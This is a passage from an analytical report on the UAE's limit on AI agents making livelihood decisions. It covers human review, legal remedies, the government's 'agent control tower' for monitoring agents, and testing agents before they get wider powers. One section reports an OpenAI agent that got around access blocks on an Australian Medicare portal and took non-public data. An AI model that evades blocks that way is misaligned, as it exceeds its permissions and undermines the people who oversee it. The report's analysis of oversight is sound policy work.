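The same reasoning fits Mariam's case fairly well. If officials stop the payment almost every time the agent recommends it, the recommendation plays the "determining role" that the court described, no matter who signs the letter. The bar would then forbid more than it seems to. Even under Khaleej Times' wording, which a quick approval seems to satisfy, a judge who followed the SCHUFA reasoning could conclude that the agent made the decision at step 5.

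EU rulings do not bind the UAE. The court was also worried about a three-party situation in which the company with the explanation was not the one that refused the loan. A ministry that runs its own agent cannot claim this problem, because it can get the agent's records and explain the outcome itself.

A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous. If officials approve 98% of an agent's recommendations, they may be signing without reading, or they may be studying every file and finding that the agent is nearly always right. The approval rate is the same in both cases, but only in the first have the officials handed over the decision.

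### The case for a signature, and Green's objection

Benefit rules cannot anticipate every hospital bill. Green, who studies government use of algorithms, accepts that officials need discretion because public policies have vague and conflicting aims and people's circumstances vary. An official can notice an unusual fact and ask about it. When an official signs the decision, the person affected also has someone who must answer for it, and that responsibility may make the official more careful.

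Green nevertheless thinks that governments rely far too heavily on human oversight. He examined 41 oversight policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Governments also tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

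Green's more serious charge is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. A ministry that would never let a doubtful system decide claims may let it recommend decisions, because an official is supposed to catch the mistakes. If something goes wrong, the ministry can blame that official. In his example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

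The UAE bar could have this effect. An agent that is not good enough to decide pensions could easily be described as one that only recommends, and the minister's red line might then reassure people more than it should. But Green's survey is from 2021, and some later evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. The West Point experiment suggests that many people resist bad advice. The Swedish results support Green's separate point that officials who overrule an algorithm often make things worse.

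Green does not conclude that software should decide alone. He wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision at all, and to show evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public would review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. For a pension agent, the evidence might come from a trial in which the ministry gave officials some recommendations it knew were wrong. If they approved most of those, the ministry would have little reason to treat their signatures as a safeguard.

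### What a real review takes

Software may save less time than ministries hope. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with a chatbot's suggestion and 38 without one. The Colorado officials saved four seconds. If a ministry expects officials to approve a recommendation in a fraction of the time a full decision took, much of the saving probably comes from officials not checking the recommendation.

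In a hypothetical example, an agent recommends stopping 1,000 payments, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. An official catches 10 of the mistakes if he spends two minutes reading the summary of each case, and 40 if he spends 12 minutes checking the records and calling the claimant. He never rejects a correct recommendation in either case.

| | Two-minute look | 12-minute check |
|---|---|---|
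| Official time for 1,000 cases | 33 hours | 200 hours |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 40 |
| People who wrongly lose a payment | 40 | 10 |
| Share of recommendations overruled | 1% | 4% |

An official with seven hours a day for casework can look quickly at 210 files or check 35 properly. If the agent sends 210 recommendations a day, the ministry needs one official for quick looks or six for proper checks. Proper checks take 167 more hours per 1,000 cases and let 30 more people keep an income, at about five and a half extra hours per person. That seems well worth the time. But if only five recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, the same extra work would help three people, at about 56 hours each, and the ministry might do more good by spending some of that time finding out why the agent makes mistakes.

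**Access to the evidence.** The official needs the bank records as well as the agent's account of them. The software's explanation is a weak substitute for the records, and Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. The claimant's evidence may be the most useful, because Mariam knows why her brother sends the money. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the person using the AI and too little on whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

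**Authority to disagree.** An official may have the authority to disagree on paper but find it hard to use. Green mentions offices that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. Such a rule may discourage careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. For an adverse decision, a ministry could require a written reason whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation, so that approving the letter to Mariam would take about as much effort as stopping it.

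**Tracked override rates.** An override rate is the share of recommendations that officials reject. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a warning that a decision is really automated. The rate is hard to interpret by itself because it also depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the example, equally careful officials overrule 4% of recommendations when 50 in 1,000 are wrong, but only 0.4% when five in 1,000 are wrong.

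A ministry could tell careful officials from careless ones by having them decide a random sample of cases before they see the agent's recommendation. Green reports that asking people for a preliminary decision can also improve their final one. The ministry would have to repeat the exercise, since habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits.

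### What the UAE has disclosed

The UAE government does not appear to have disclosed how long officials spend on a case that an agent has prepared, whether they see the evidence or only a summary, whether they can overrule an agent without a superior's permission, or how often they do so.

The available descriptions are general. *Human-centric AI*, an article in the Indian magazine The Week, reports that UAE officials will remain responsible for "exercising judgment over consequential matters", but does not specify which matters are consequential or what exercising judgment involves. It also reports that dedicated teams will oversee the work and that the government will measure efficiency and productivity. Those measurements could weaken review if they reward officials for closing more cases, because an official who took the time to ring Mariam would close fewer.

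The plan to train 80,000 federal employees may help, especially if it includes practice at finding an agent's mistakes. Green interprets the research as showing that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

Mike Horseman, a partner at Deloitte Middle East, said governments will need clear rules on when an agent requires human approval and how its decisions are recorded (Al Hammadi, *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*). He was giving general advice, and the article does not report that Abu Dhabi has adopted such rules.

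The closest thing to a published review time is MoHRE's figure of less than a minute per transaction, for a process where software checks most of the documents. The figure does not measure how long an official spends on an application that the software would refuse.

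## The legal force of the bar and how a person can appeal

No published law, Cabinet resolution or official guideline appears to contain the bar, so it rests on Al Olama's spoken remarks. The UAE also has no general AI law. *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, by the law firm Al Tamimi, explains that the rules on AI are spread across the penal code, civil law, cybercrime law and data protection law.

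A minister in Al Olama's position can still influence ministries by speaking in public. A director general who hears him call livelihoods a red line will probably hesitate to let an agent cancel pensions. But the government has not announced a penalty for a ministry that lets an agent make such a decision, or a way to determine whether a ministry has done so. It may have sent ministries an internal instruction, but someone who lost a permit could hardly rely on a document they had never seen.

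The bar is also easy to change. Amending a federal decree-law normally takes another decree-law, which the Cabinet must approve before the president issues it, but Al Olama could loosen the bar in his next speech or stop mentioning it. The public might not find out until an AI agent refused someone.

This flexibility has some value while nobody has defined a livelihood decision, because a law written now could entrench a bad definition. Slow lawmaking is a less convincing excuse, since the Cabinet's secretary-general said in January that the government had updated 90% of federal legislation (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

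### A written target and a spoken limit

In May the Cabinet approved a framework that assigns each ministry and federal body its role in the agentic AI programme. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each body forms a team under its minister or head. The teams work towards moving at least 50% of federal services and operations to agentic AI, set targets and choose indicators to measure progress. The announcement does not mention any decisions that agents may not make, or any that an official must approve.

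Ministries therefore have a written target for adopting agents but, as far as outsiders can tell, only a spoken limit on what the agents may decide. A UAE Government web page from September describes a framework that "mandates" the 50% target and will enable AI systems to make decisions, among other things. If the target and the bar conflict, an official who wants to keep agents away from pensions has less written authority to cite than a colleague who wants to meet the target.

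The Cabinet could fix this without defining "livelihood". At the same May meeting, it approved a list of services to convert first, grouped into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The announcement does not name the services. If the list includes work permits, the Cabinet could remove them or require officials to make every refusal.

In May the UAE approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in healthcare, which will cover safety standards, legal liability and patients' rights. In WAM's version of Al Olama's remark, the red line protects both life and livelihood. Patients may therefore get protection in law, while people who depend on a permit or pension still have only the minister's statement to rely on.

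### Whose approval the practical guide requires

The national committee's August guide to service design requires the customer, rather than an official, to give approval before an agent acts. The agent must first explain the steps to the customer, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). This stops an agent from filing an application that a shopkeeper does not want. It does not help her if the ministry refuses her application, because a refusal does not require her approval.

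AI assistants hand a request and its details over to an employee in exceptional cases and when there is a technical failure. News reports do not specify whether a refusal counts as exceptional. Mohammed bin Taliah, the assistant minister who presented the guide, seems to want AI assistants to handle some exceptional cases themselves. In Gulf News' *What if you could just tell the government what you need*, he describes a fully functioning assistant as one that can handle such cases until it reaches a clear outcome.

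These safeguards also work only when the customer has asked for something. Mariam, the seamstress in the earlier example, made no request, so she had nothing to approve.

### Official statements about human authority

Nine months before Al Olama's statement, Maryam Al Hammadi made a stronger one. She told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "AI may inform decision-making, but responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human."

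Taken as a general rule, her remark would go further than the bar, since it would also seem to cover passport renewals, which Al Olama is content to leave to agents. But she was speaking about a system that helps the government write and update legislation, and three months later the prime minister announced a plan for agents to make decisions autonomously. Her remark is good evidence that senior officials want people in charge of lawmaking, but it does little to show that a similar rule applies to permit offices.

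The government also has a principle of "human leads, AI enables", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*. The principle is too vague to settle a case, because a manager who sets an agent's goals and reads a monthly report is arguably leading the agent.

The UAE's AI Charter is a little more specific. Its principles include human oversight, transparency and accountability, but it is not binding, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. Oversight is also a weaker requirement than the bar, because an official who checks a sample of refusals every month is overseeing the agent even though the agent made all the refusals.

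### The new Authority

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority is the most obvious body to turn the bar into a written rule. The government created it in June 2026 by merging Al Olama's AI office with the federal digital government department and the UAE Data Office. Al Olama chairs it, and it reports directly to the Cabinet. According to Zawya's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*, the authority will propose legislation, set standards for managing AI and ensure that federal bodies comply.

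The Authority's power over a ministry that ignored its standards is less clear. Mondaq noted that officials had not published the legal instruments the Authority would use or explained whether it could enforce rules directly. Al Tamimi's lawyers thought its practical importance would depend on whether it had the power to make rules, supervise and enforce.

The Authority's duties also conflict. It leads the national AI strategy and oversees the design and delivery of digital services, so it would be promoting agents while checking whether they had crossed the red line. An independent auditor would have less reason to overlook a violation. Still, Al Olama presumably knows what he meant by the bar, and as chairman he could ask his staff to write it down, which would answer many questions even if it ran to only a page or two.

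### Which bodies the bar covers

The bar most clearly covers federal ministries and agencies, and the Authority's compliance role covers the same bodies. The Authority's only published function for the emirates is aligning federal and local digital projects, which does not obviously include stopping an emirate from using an agent.

Two weeks after the bar, WAM reported that when a trader in Ajman renews a licence through the emirate's AI assistant, the assistant also coordinates with the municipality if the shop's tenancy contract needs renewing. A mistake about the lease could hold up the licence. Abu Dhabi's services platform processes 95% of requests using AI, and Dubai's electricity and water authority converted 16 of its 21 services to "autonomous" ones in under 90 days. WAM described human oversight "where required" as an essential part of these changes, but did not specify where it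 is required.

It is less clear whether the bar covers state-owned companies. Suppose a federally owned port company uses an agent to decide which lorry drivers may enter. If the agent cancels the gate pass of a driver named Yusuf, he loses his work. The company is not a ministry and may not consider itself "in government", but the effect on Yusuf is the same as if a ministry had cancelled his pass.

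A ministry probably can't avoid the bar by using a private contractor. If it hires a company to run an agent that decides pensions, those decisions are still the ministry's. In November the Cabinet added a section on buying AI to the federal government's financial policies, according to WAM. WAM's summary doesn't describe the section's contents, but rules like these could require ministries to write the bar into their contracts. A supplier that broke it could then lose the contract, a more definite consequence than any the government has announced for a ministry.

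### The data protection law and its exemption

The UAE has a binding law on automated decisions. Article 18 of the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) gives people the right to object to decisions that result from automated processing, particularly those that have a legal effect on them or harm them. An organisation must also involve a person in reviewing such a decision if the individual asks.

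The right to object doesn't apply if the person agreed to automated processing in a contract or gave valid consent beforehand, or if another law requires the processing. But the law's definition of automated processing includes systems with "limited human supervision and intervention", so a company might not escape Article 18 by having an employee glance at the software's decisions and approve them. On paper, this is broader than the EU's rule, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

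Article 18 would suit Mariam well, but she can't use it against a ministry because Article 2 exempts government data and "governmental entities which control or process Personal Data". The law defines neither term, but a federal ministry is almost certainly a governmental entity.

The law treats state-owned companies differently. It regulates "establishments", which it defines to include companies that the federal or a local government owns wholly or partly. It therefore probably covers Yusuf's port company, unless the company operates in a free zone with its own data protection law or a court decides that the company's records are government data. The table compares the law's likely scope with the bar's.

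| Who makes the decision | Does the bar apply? | Does the data protection law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ministry | Yes | No |
| Emirate department | Officials have not said | Probably not |
| State-owned company | Uncertain | Probably, unless the records are government data |
| Contractor running a ministry's agent | Probably, through the ministry | Doubtful, because the records may be government data |

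The bar and the law mostly protect different people. The minister's promise covers someone refused by a ministry, but that person has no right to object under Article 18. Yusuf probably does have that right, though the promise may not cover him.

Yusuf's right would be fairly weak in practice. He could ask the port company, free of charge, what decisions it had made about him by automated processing, but the company would not have to tell him unless he asked. If he had signed a contract that allowed automated decisions, he could not object to the cancellation. He could probably still ask for a human review, since the paragraph on reviews has no exceptions.

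If the company ignored Yusuf, he could complain to the UAE Data Office. The law sets no deadline for the office to decide. Before challenging its decision any further, a person must send a written grievance to the office's director general within 30 days. The director general then has another 30 days to answer. Yusuf could be without work for months. Even if he won, the complaints article provides for penalties against the company and does not mention returning his pass.

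The Data Office never became fully operational before the new Authority absorbed it, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The Cabinet was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months of the law's date in September 2021, but it had still not done so by mid-June 2026, more than four years after the deadline. This also delays compliance, because organisations have six months to comply once the regulations are issued, and the Cabinet can extend this by another six. If the Cabinet issued them in January 2027, Yusuf's employer's port might not have to comply fully until January 2028.

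Morgan Lewis expects the Authority to finish the regulations and begin real enforcement, but is unsure how soon. The firm notes that two financial free zones, in Dubai and Abu Dhabi, already have data protection commissioners who issue decisions and impose sanctions, so the Authority has working examples inside the country. Better enforcement would help Yusuf, but it would help Mariam only if the government also narrowed the exemption for its own departments.

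### What a refused person can do

Mariam first has to find out what happened and why. Khaleej Times reported that the practical guide requires services to keep customers informed and make the final outcome clear. But a notice that says only "Your payment has stopped" makes the outcome clear without giving the reason.

She may also never learn that an agent was involved. The data protection law's right to ask about automated decisions does not apply to the ministry, and the AI Charter's transparency principle is not binding. Public descriptions of the framework and the guide do not mention a duty to tell people that an agent helped decide against them. Someone who applies through Mira, the government's assistant, will know that she is talking to software, but she may not know whether the ministry uses another agent to judge her application.

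The guide provides for customers to object or make corrections. If the ministry offers such a channel for payments it stops on its own initiative, Mariam could use it to explain that her brother was paying a hospital bill. Reports on the guide do not give a deadline for objecting or for the ministry's answer, or mention whether a payment continues in the meantime.

For work permits, the "customer" is usually the employer. If a nurse's permit is refused because her passport was badly scanned and the hospital does not object, she may have no standing to complain through the same channel. MoHRE could fix this by also sending the refusal to the worker and accepting her corrections.

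Mariam's formal remedies come from laws and rules outside the documents on AI. She could in principle sue, because Article 102 of the UAE constitution gives federal courts jurisdiction over administrative disputes between individuals and the federation. General administrative law or the rules of her benefit scheme would set time limits, any duty to give reasons and any requirement to complain to the ministry first, so these may differ between a pension and a permit.

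She might not need to rely on the bar in court. Her best argument is that the scheme exempts help with medical bills, and that argument is equally strong whether an official or an agent made the mistake. Robodebt's debts were invalid for a similar reason. Income averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, regardless of whether software or officials did the arithmetic.

The bar would matter more to the cook with fifteen years' experience and no diploma. If screening software gives him a low score and MoHRE refuses his permit, he may be unable to prove the score wrong, because reasonable people could disagree about it. His complaint would be that a person should have made that judgment. To win on this point, he would probably need a written rule that requires a human decision and evidence, such as the system's logs, that no human made one. At present, the only source he could cite for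 such a rule is a newspaper report of a panel discussion.

### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Doumba, the Gabonese minister on the October panel, said that if an agent harms a citizen, "the institution that has deployed it" is responsible, not the agent. Accountability would therefore "always be tied to a human", WAM quoted him as saying.

Doumba was stating a sensible principle, not describing UAE law. Under it, Mariam could take her complaint to the ministry, which could not send her to the company that built the software. But his conclusion about a human does not quite follow, because a ministry can accept responsibility, apologise and repay the money even if no official examined the case or answers for it personally.

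It may also be hard to tell which institution deployed the agent. Suppose Mira enters the wrong passport number on a permit application, and MoHRE refuses it because the number does not match. The people who run Mira may think the ministry should have noticed the error, while the ministry may think it judged the form correctly. The government's new FedAI platform could add a third party, because it lets federal bodies share the agents they develop. It would probably be fairest to applicants if the body that issued the refusal had to handle the complaint, and the agencies settled the cause afterwards.

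Doumba also said that governments should be able to reverse an agent's actions. The speed of the reversal matters a lot to someone who depends on a monthly payment. If the ministry takes three months to restore Mariam's Dh3,000, it will owe her Dh9,000, and she may have had to borrow to pay her rent. The agent's mistake would cost her nothing if the ministry kept paying her until an official had dealt with her objection.

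## How agents are monitored and how they could earn wider powers

Al Olama's main assurance about the AI agents already in use is that every agent in the federal government must connect to a system he calls the "agent control tower". The tower logs each agent's every action and "thought", and human staff and other AI agents audit the agents continuously. He suggested that no one had mentioned the tower in public before, according to Khaleej Times.

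A "thought" here is presumably the text that many AI models write while working out what to do next. In a passport renewal, the log might record that the agent opened the holder's file, noted that the photograph was too old and decided to ask for a new one. An agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its action, so auditors also need the documents it read and a record of what it did.

Gulf News reported that the audits should ensure agents don't exceed their authority. But an agent can stay within its authority and still make a bad decision. The agent in Mariam's case was allowed to classify bank transfers, and it wrongly classified her brother's help with a hospital bill as income. An audit that checked only whether agents exceeded their authority would miss this mistake. To catch it, an auditor would have to read the bank records and apply the scheme's rules, which amounts to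 deciding the case again.

### What the government has not disclosed

The government does not appear to have said who runs the tower. The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority is an obvious candidate, although Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* does not list a tower among the authority's functions. The tower could also be part of FedAI, the platform on which ministries will develop and run their agents, but WAM's summary of the November strategy describes FedAI without mentioning the tower.

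It is also unclear whether the tower can stop an action before it takes effect. Sky News Arabia reported that the monitoring should catch unexpected behaviour and deal with it immediately, which suggests that somebody can at least step in. If the tower could hold every instruction to stop a payment until an official approved it, it would enforce much of the bar by itself. If it only keeps a log, an auditor may find out only after Mariam has lost her payment.

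Nobody has disclosed how many cases humans check. Suppose federal agents make a million decisions a day, and 50 auditors each check 100 of them, or 0.5% in total. If one decision in 10,000 were wrong, agents would make 100 mistakes a day, and the auditors would come across one about every two days. In practice, the auditors would have to rely on other agents to choose which cases to check, so the quality of those agents matters more than the number of auditors.

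The government does not appear to publish audit results either. Outsiders can't tell whether an audit has ever found an agent exceeding its authority, or what happened to the agent afterward.

The tower's coverage may have gaps too. The tower is a federal system, so it probably doesn't cover agents in Ajman or Dubai. It may also not cover MoHRE's quota system, because that system is probably not an agent.

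### Identity, authority and independent records

Monitoring is more useful if auditors can tell which agent acted and what it had permission to do. In *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, McMullen called the tower "a serious step" and proposed three additions. Each agent should have a verifiable identity that links it to an accountable person or institution. Its authority should cover a specific task for a limited time, and the government should be able to revoke it everywhere at once. Finally, an auditor should be able to verify the record of an agent's actions without relying on the agent or its supplier.

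The second addition is the most relevant to the bar. A pension agent might have authority to read files and draft letters until 30 June, but no authority to stop a payment. If the payment system checked that authority each time, it would reject the agent's attempt to stop Mariam's money. Enforcing the bar would then no longer depend on every ministry remembering the minister's panel remarks.

McMullen runs AmanTrue, which builds security systems for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in governments adopting these ideas. But banks have long limited their employees' authority in similar ways. Al Olama's own comparison with banks included "maker and checker" systems, in which one employee prepares a transaction and another must approve it.

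McMullen also acknowledges that an agent with valid credentials can still be badly designed. For example, an agent with a verified identity and limited powers could still misread a nurse's passport.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the breach using documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. Early on 19 June it retrieved public and non-public data from another agency's statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

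Medicare's web portal had refused some of an OpenAI agent's requests. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor.

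An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

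The UAE's control tower would not have recorded an attack like this, because it monitors the government's own agents and the intruder belonged to a foreign company. Ordinary cybersecurity has to deal with agents from outside. The delay is still relevant to the tower, because logging every action is of limited use if nobody notices the important entry. OpenAI evidently had records of what its agent had done, since it discovered the breach by reviewing them, but it took up to eight weeks to find the relevant one.

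McMullen's lesson is that governments need to keep their own records instead of relying on an account from the supplier whose agent was involved. The UAE may already have such records for its own agents, which is an advantage of the tower.

Al Olama told the panel that trust would take a long time to recover after one case where "AI exits the sandbox and goes and harms people", The National reported. (A sandbox is a closed environment where developers can test software safely.) The Medicare agent did little harm when it went beyond its permissions, but a government agent that did the same in a pension system could stop thousands of payments.

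### How reliable agents are now

There is little public evidence on how well AI agents decide cases like Mariam's. The Colorado and Los Angeles experiments studied people who had help from software, not agents handling claims from start to finish. A ministry would therefore have to test an agent on its own files before trusting it.

Language models tend to favour their own output when they grade written work, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. This is worrying when agents audit other agents, especially if both run on the same model, because the auditor may accept the same mistakes. The government could test the auditing agents by planting known errors in the logs and counting how many they catch.

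A single test can also hide inconsistency. If an agent handles a file correctly nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are random, it will get the same file right eight times in a row only 43% of the time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure of this consistency for customer service agents in *τ-bench*. Their scores are out of date, but the measure still suits government work, where two people with identical files should get the same answer.

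The UAE could add a lot to this evidence. In May the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was already running around 140 agentic AI assistants, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) reported that the state oil company ADNOC had more than 115 agents in areas such as finance and auditing. Neither report gives an error rate.

### A possible route to wider powers

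Al Olama tied the bar to the present state of the technology but did not name a test for lifting it. The Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported that services affecting people's lives or livelihoods need stricter standards and remain out of scope because of current risks. Unless the bar is permanent, the government needs a way to decide when an agent is good enough.

The following route is a suggestion for how an agent that handles work permit renewals could earn more authority. The government has not proposed it.

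1. **Shadow running.** The agent decides real applications, but its decisions have no effect. An official decides each application without seeing the agent's answer.
2. **Comparison with officials.** Experienced reviewers examine every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. They also check a random sample of agreements, since the agent and the official may both be wrong.
3. **Reversible approvals.** The agent may approve straightforward renewals, and officials make every refusal. If the agent approves someone by mistake, the ministry gives the worker and employer time to put things right before it withdraws the permit.
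4. **Wider authority.** The agent may make one narrow type of adverse decision, which takes effect only after a delay. If the applicant objects during the delay, an official decides.

The comparison has to count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately. In an invented example, the agent and the officials disagree about 300 of 10,000 permit renewals, and the reviewers side with the agent in 200 cases and the officials in 100. The agent made half as many mistakes in these cases, but if 90 of its 100 were wrong refusals, compared with 40 of the officials' 200, more people would wrongly lose their permits with the agent in charge. A ministry that reported only overall accuracy would miss a problem like this.

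Shadow running also can't test everything an agent does. A live agent might ask the hospital for a clearer scan of the nurse's passport, but a shadow agent can't contact anyone without affecting the case. The government wouldn't learn how well the agent handles such exchanges until the third stage, which is a good reason to limit that stage to decisions the government can easily reverse.

Before the third stage, officials would have to decide whether the bar covers approvals. If it does, the government would have to relax it at that stage. If it covers only adverse decisions, the government could wait until the fourth stage to relax it.

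A good record also applies only to the version of the agent that earned it. Suppliers often replace their models within months, and a new version that is better on average may still fail on files that the old one handled well. The ministry could run each new version on files saved from earlier tests, which would be quick because reviewers had already established the right answers. The ministry would also need some new files, in case the developers had tuned the agent to the old ones.

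### How many cases a test needs

An agent that makes no mistakes in 100 cases may still be unreliable. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has a 13% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error.

If an agent makes no errors in *n* cases, the ministry can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that an agent with error rate *p* makes no errors in *n* cases, to 0.05. With no errors in 3,000 cases, the ministry could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. To show that it was below 1 in 10,000, the ministry would need about 30,000 cases with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error.

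A large service could manage this. At MoHRE's old figure of 10 minutes per transaction, checking 30,000 cases would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. Harder cases would take longer, but a government that trains 80,000 employees to use AI could probably assign a few dozen of them to check whether it works.

Two conditions are harder to meet. First, the reviewers have to recognise errors. If they notice only half of the agent's mistakes, the ministry needs 60,000 apparently clean cases instead of 30,000. Second, the cases have to be independent. Thirty thousand renewals from one quiet month might all come before a change in the rules or a faulty update, and would be weak evidence of how the agent performs afterwards.

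**Small groups need their own samples.** The table shows what a ministry would learn from checking 30,000 random applications and finding no errors. It assumes the agent would refuse 5% of applications and 1% of applicants have documents in a script the software rarely processes.

| Cases | Number in the sample | Error rate the test could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
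| Proposed refusals | 1,500 | Above 1 in 500 |
| Applicants with the rare script | 300 | Above 1 in 100 |
| Proposed refusals in that group | 15 | Above about 1 in 5 |

The last row matters most for livelihoods, but the test provides almost no evidence about it. The agent could wrongly refuse 1 in 10 people in this group and still have a good chance of making no mistakes in those 15 cases. The ministry could deliberately collect more files from the group, but getting 30,000 proposed refusals from it would take about 60 million ordinary applications.

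For some groups, then, no realistic test could show that an agent makes fewer than 1 mistake in 10,000. The ministry could keep officials in charge of those cases, or it could require only that the agent make fewer mistakes than the officials. If officials wrongly refuse 1 in 50 people in the group, 150 proposed refusals without an error would be good evidence that the agent meets that standard. This seems fairer, since these people are already subject to the officials' mistakes. But the ministry would first have to measure how often its own staff are wrong.

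### Whether one failure would destroy trust

Al Olama told the panel that governments could easily lose people's trust in AI agents and would struggle to win it back, according to The National. Psychologists have found more support for the claim that trust is easily lost than for the claim that it is hard to regain.

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) asked students to rate how imagined news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news generally lowered trust more than good news raised it.

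People may be even less forgiving of software. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

A failure in one government system can also affect trust in others. In 13 experiments for *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2022) found that people generalised more from an AI system's failure than from a human's, because they assume AI systems are much alike. If a pension agent wrongly stopped payments, people might also stop trusting the agent that renews passports, even if that agent worked properly. A government that wants to use agents widely therefore has its own reason to keep them away from the riskiest decisions.

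The evidence that trust returns slowly is more mixed. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants played a money game with a partner who let them down. Participants trusted the partner again after several rounds of good behavior, but if the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even with an apology.

People don't always start out distrusting algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people often followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

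These experiments mostly involved Americans who stood to lose a few dollars in a game, which is very different from losing a pension in Sharjah. Still, they suggest that the government's behaviour after a failure matters a lot. Mariam might forgive a ministry that admitted the mistake and repaid her within a week, but she would have much less reason to forgive one that knew about the fault for months and said nothing. Australian ministers and officials did something similar when they continued Robodebt long after its problems were plain.

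Al Olama's fear of losing trust could tempt officials to keep mistakes quiet, since one mistake might undo years of work. Publishing the tower's audit results on a fixed schedule would reduce that temptation, because nobody would have to decide each time whether to reveal bad news. It would also get people used to agents failing sometimes, so one failure would be less of a shock.

### The pressure to expand

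Federal officials have strong personal reasons to use agents more widely. In April, Sheikh Mohammed announced that ministers, directors general and whole federal entities would be assessed on their speed of adoption, according to WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). At the retreat in May, he said every minister and official would leave with a clear plan and a binding timetable, Emarat Al Youm reported. Al Gergawi told the same audience that training in agentic AI would be directly linked to promotions, appointments and performance evaluations.

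Al Olama has added to this pressure himself, warning in May that governments that fall behind on agentic AI risk "a widening capability gap". In June, 50 federal entities began a three-month phase to identify and launch AI-powered functions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*. Three months is probably too short to test an agent that refuses permits, though it is long enough to launch one that summarises documents.

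The programme has some safeguards against haste. The April announcement promised a phased rollout based on continuous assessment of performance and impact. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI* lists both speed and quality of implementation among the measures. The 50% target also leaves room to exclude decisions that affect livelihoods.

That room will shrink if the programme succeeds. Al Gergawi said in May that he was confident the government would exceed 50%. Ministries will presumably convert the easiest services first, so a director general who still has to show progress in 2028 will have harder ones left. By then agents will have handled millions of passport renewals and similar tasks, and officials may cite that record as proof that agents are ready for more. But even a flawless record of passport renewals would not show whether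 an agent can decide if money from a brother counts as income.

People whose promotions depend on using an agent should not decide whether it has passed its tests. An outside auditor could choose the sample, check the refusals and publish the result before a ministry moved to the next stage. The government could also assess directors general on how many people their agents wrongly refuse and how quickly they correct those mistakes. A director general who kept an unreliable agent away from pensions would then get credit for it at the annual review.
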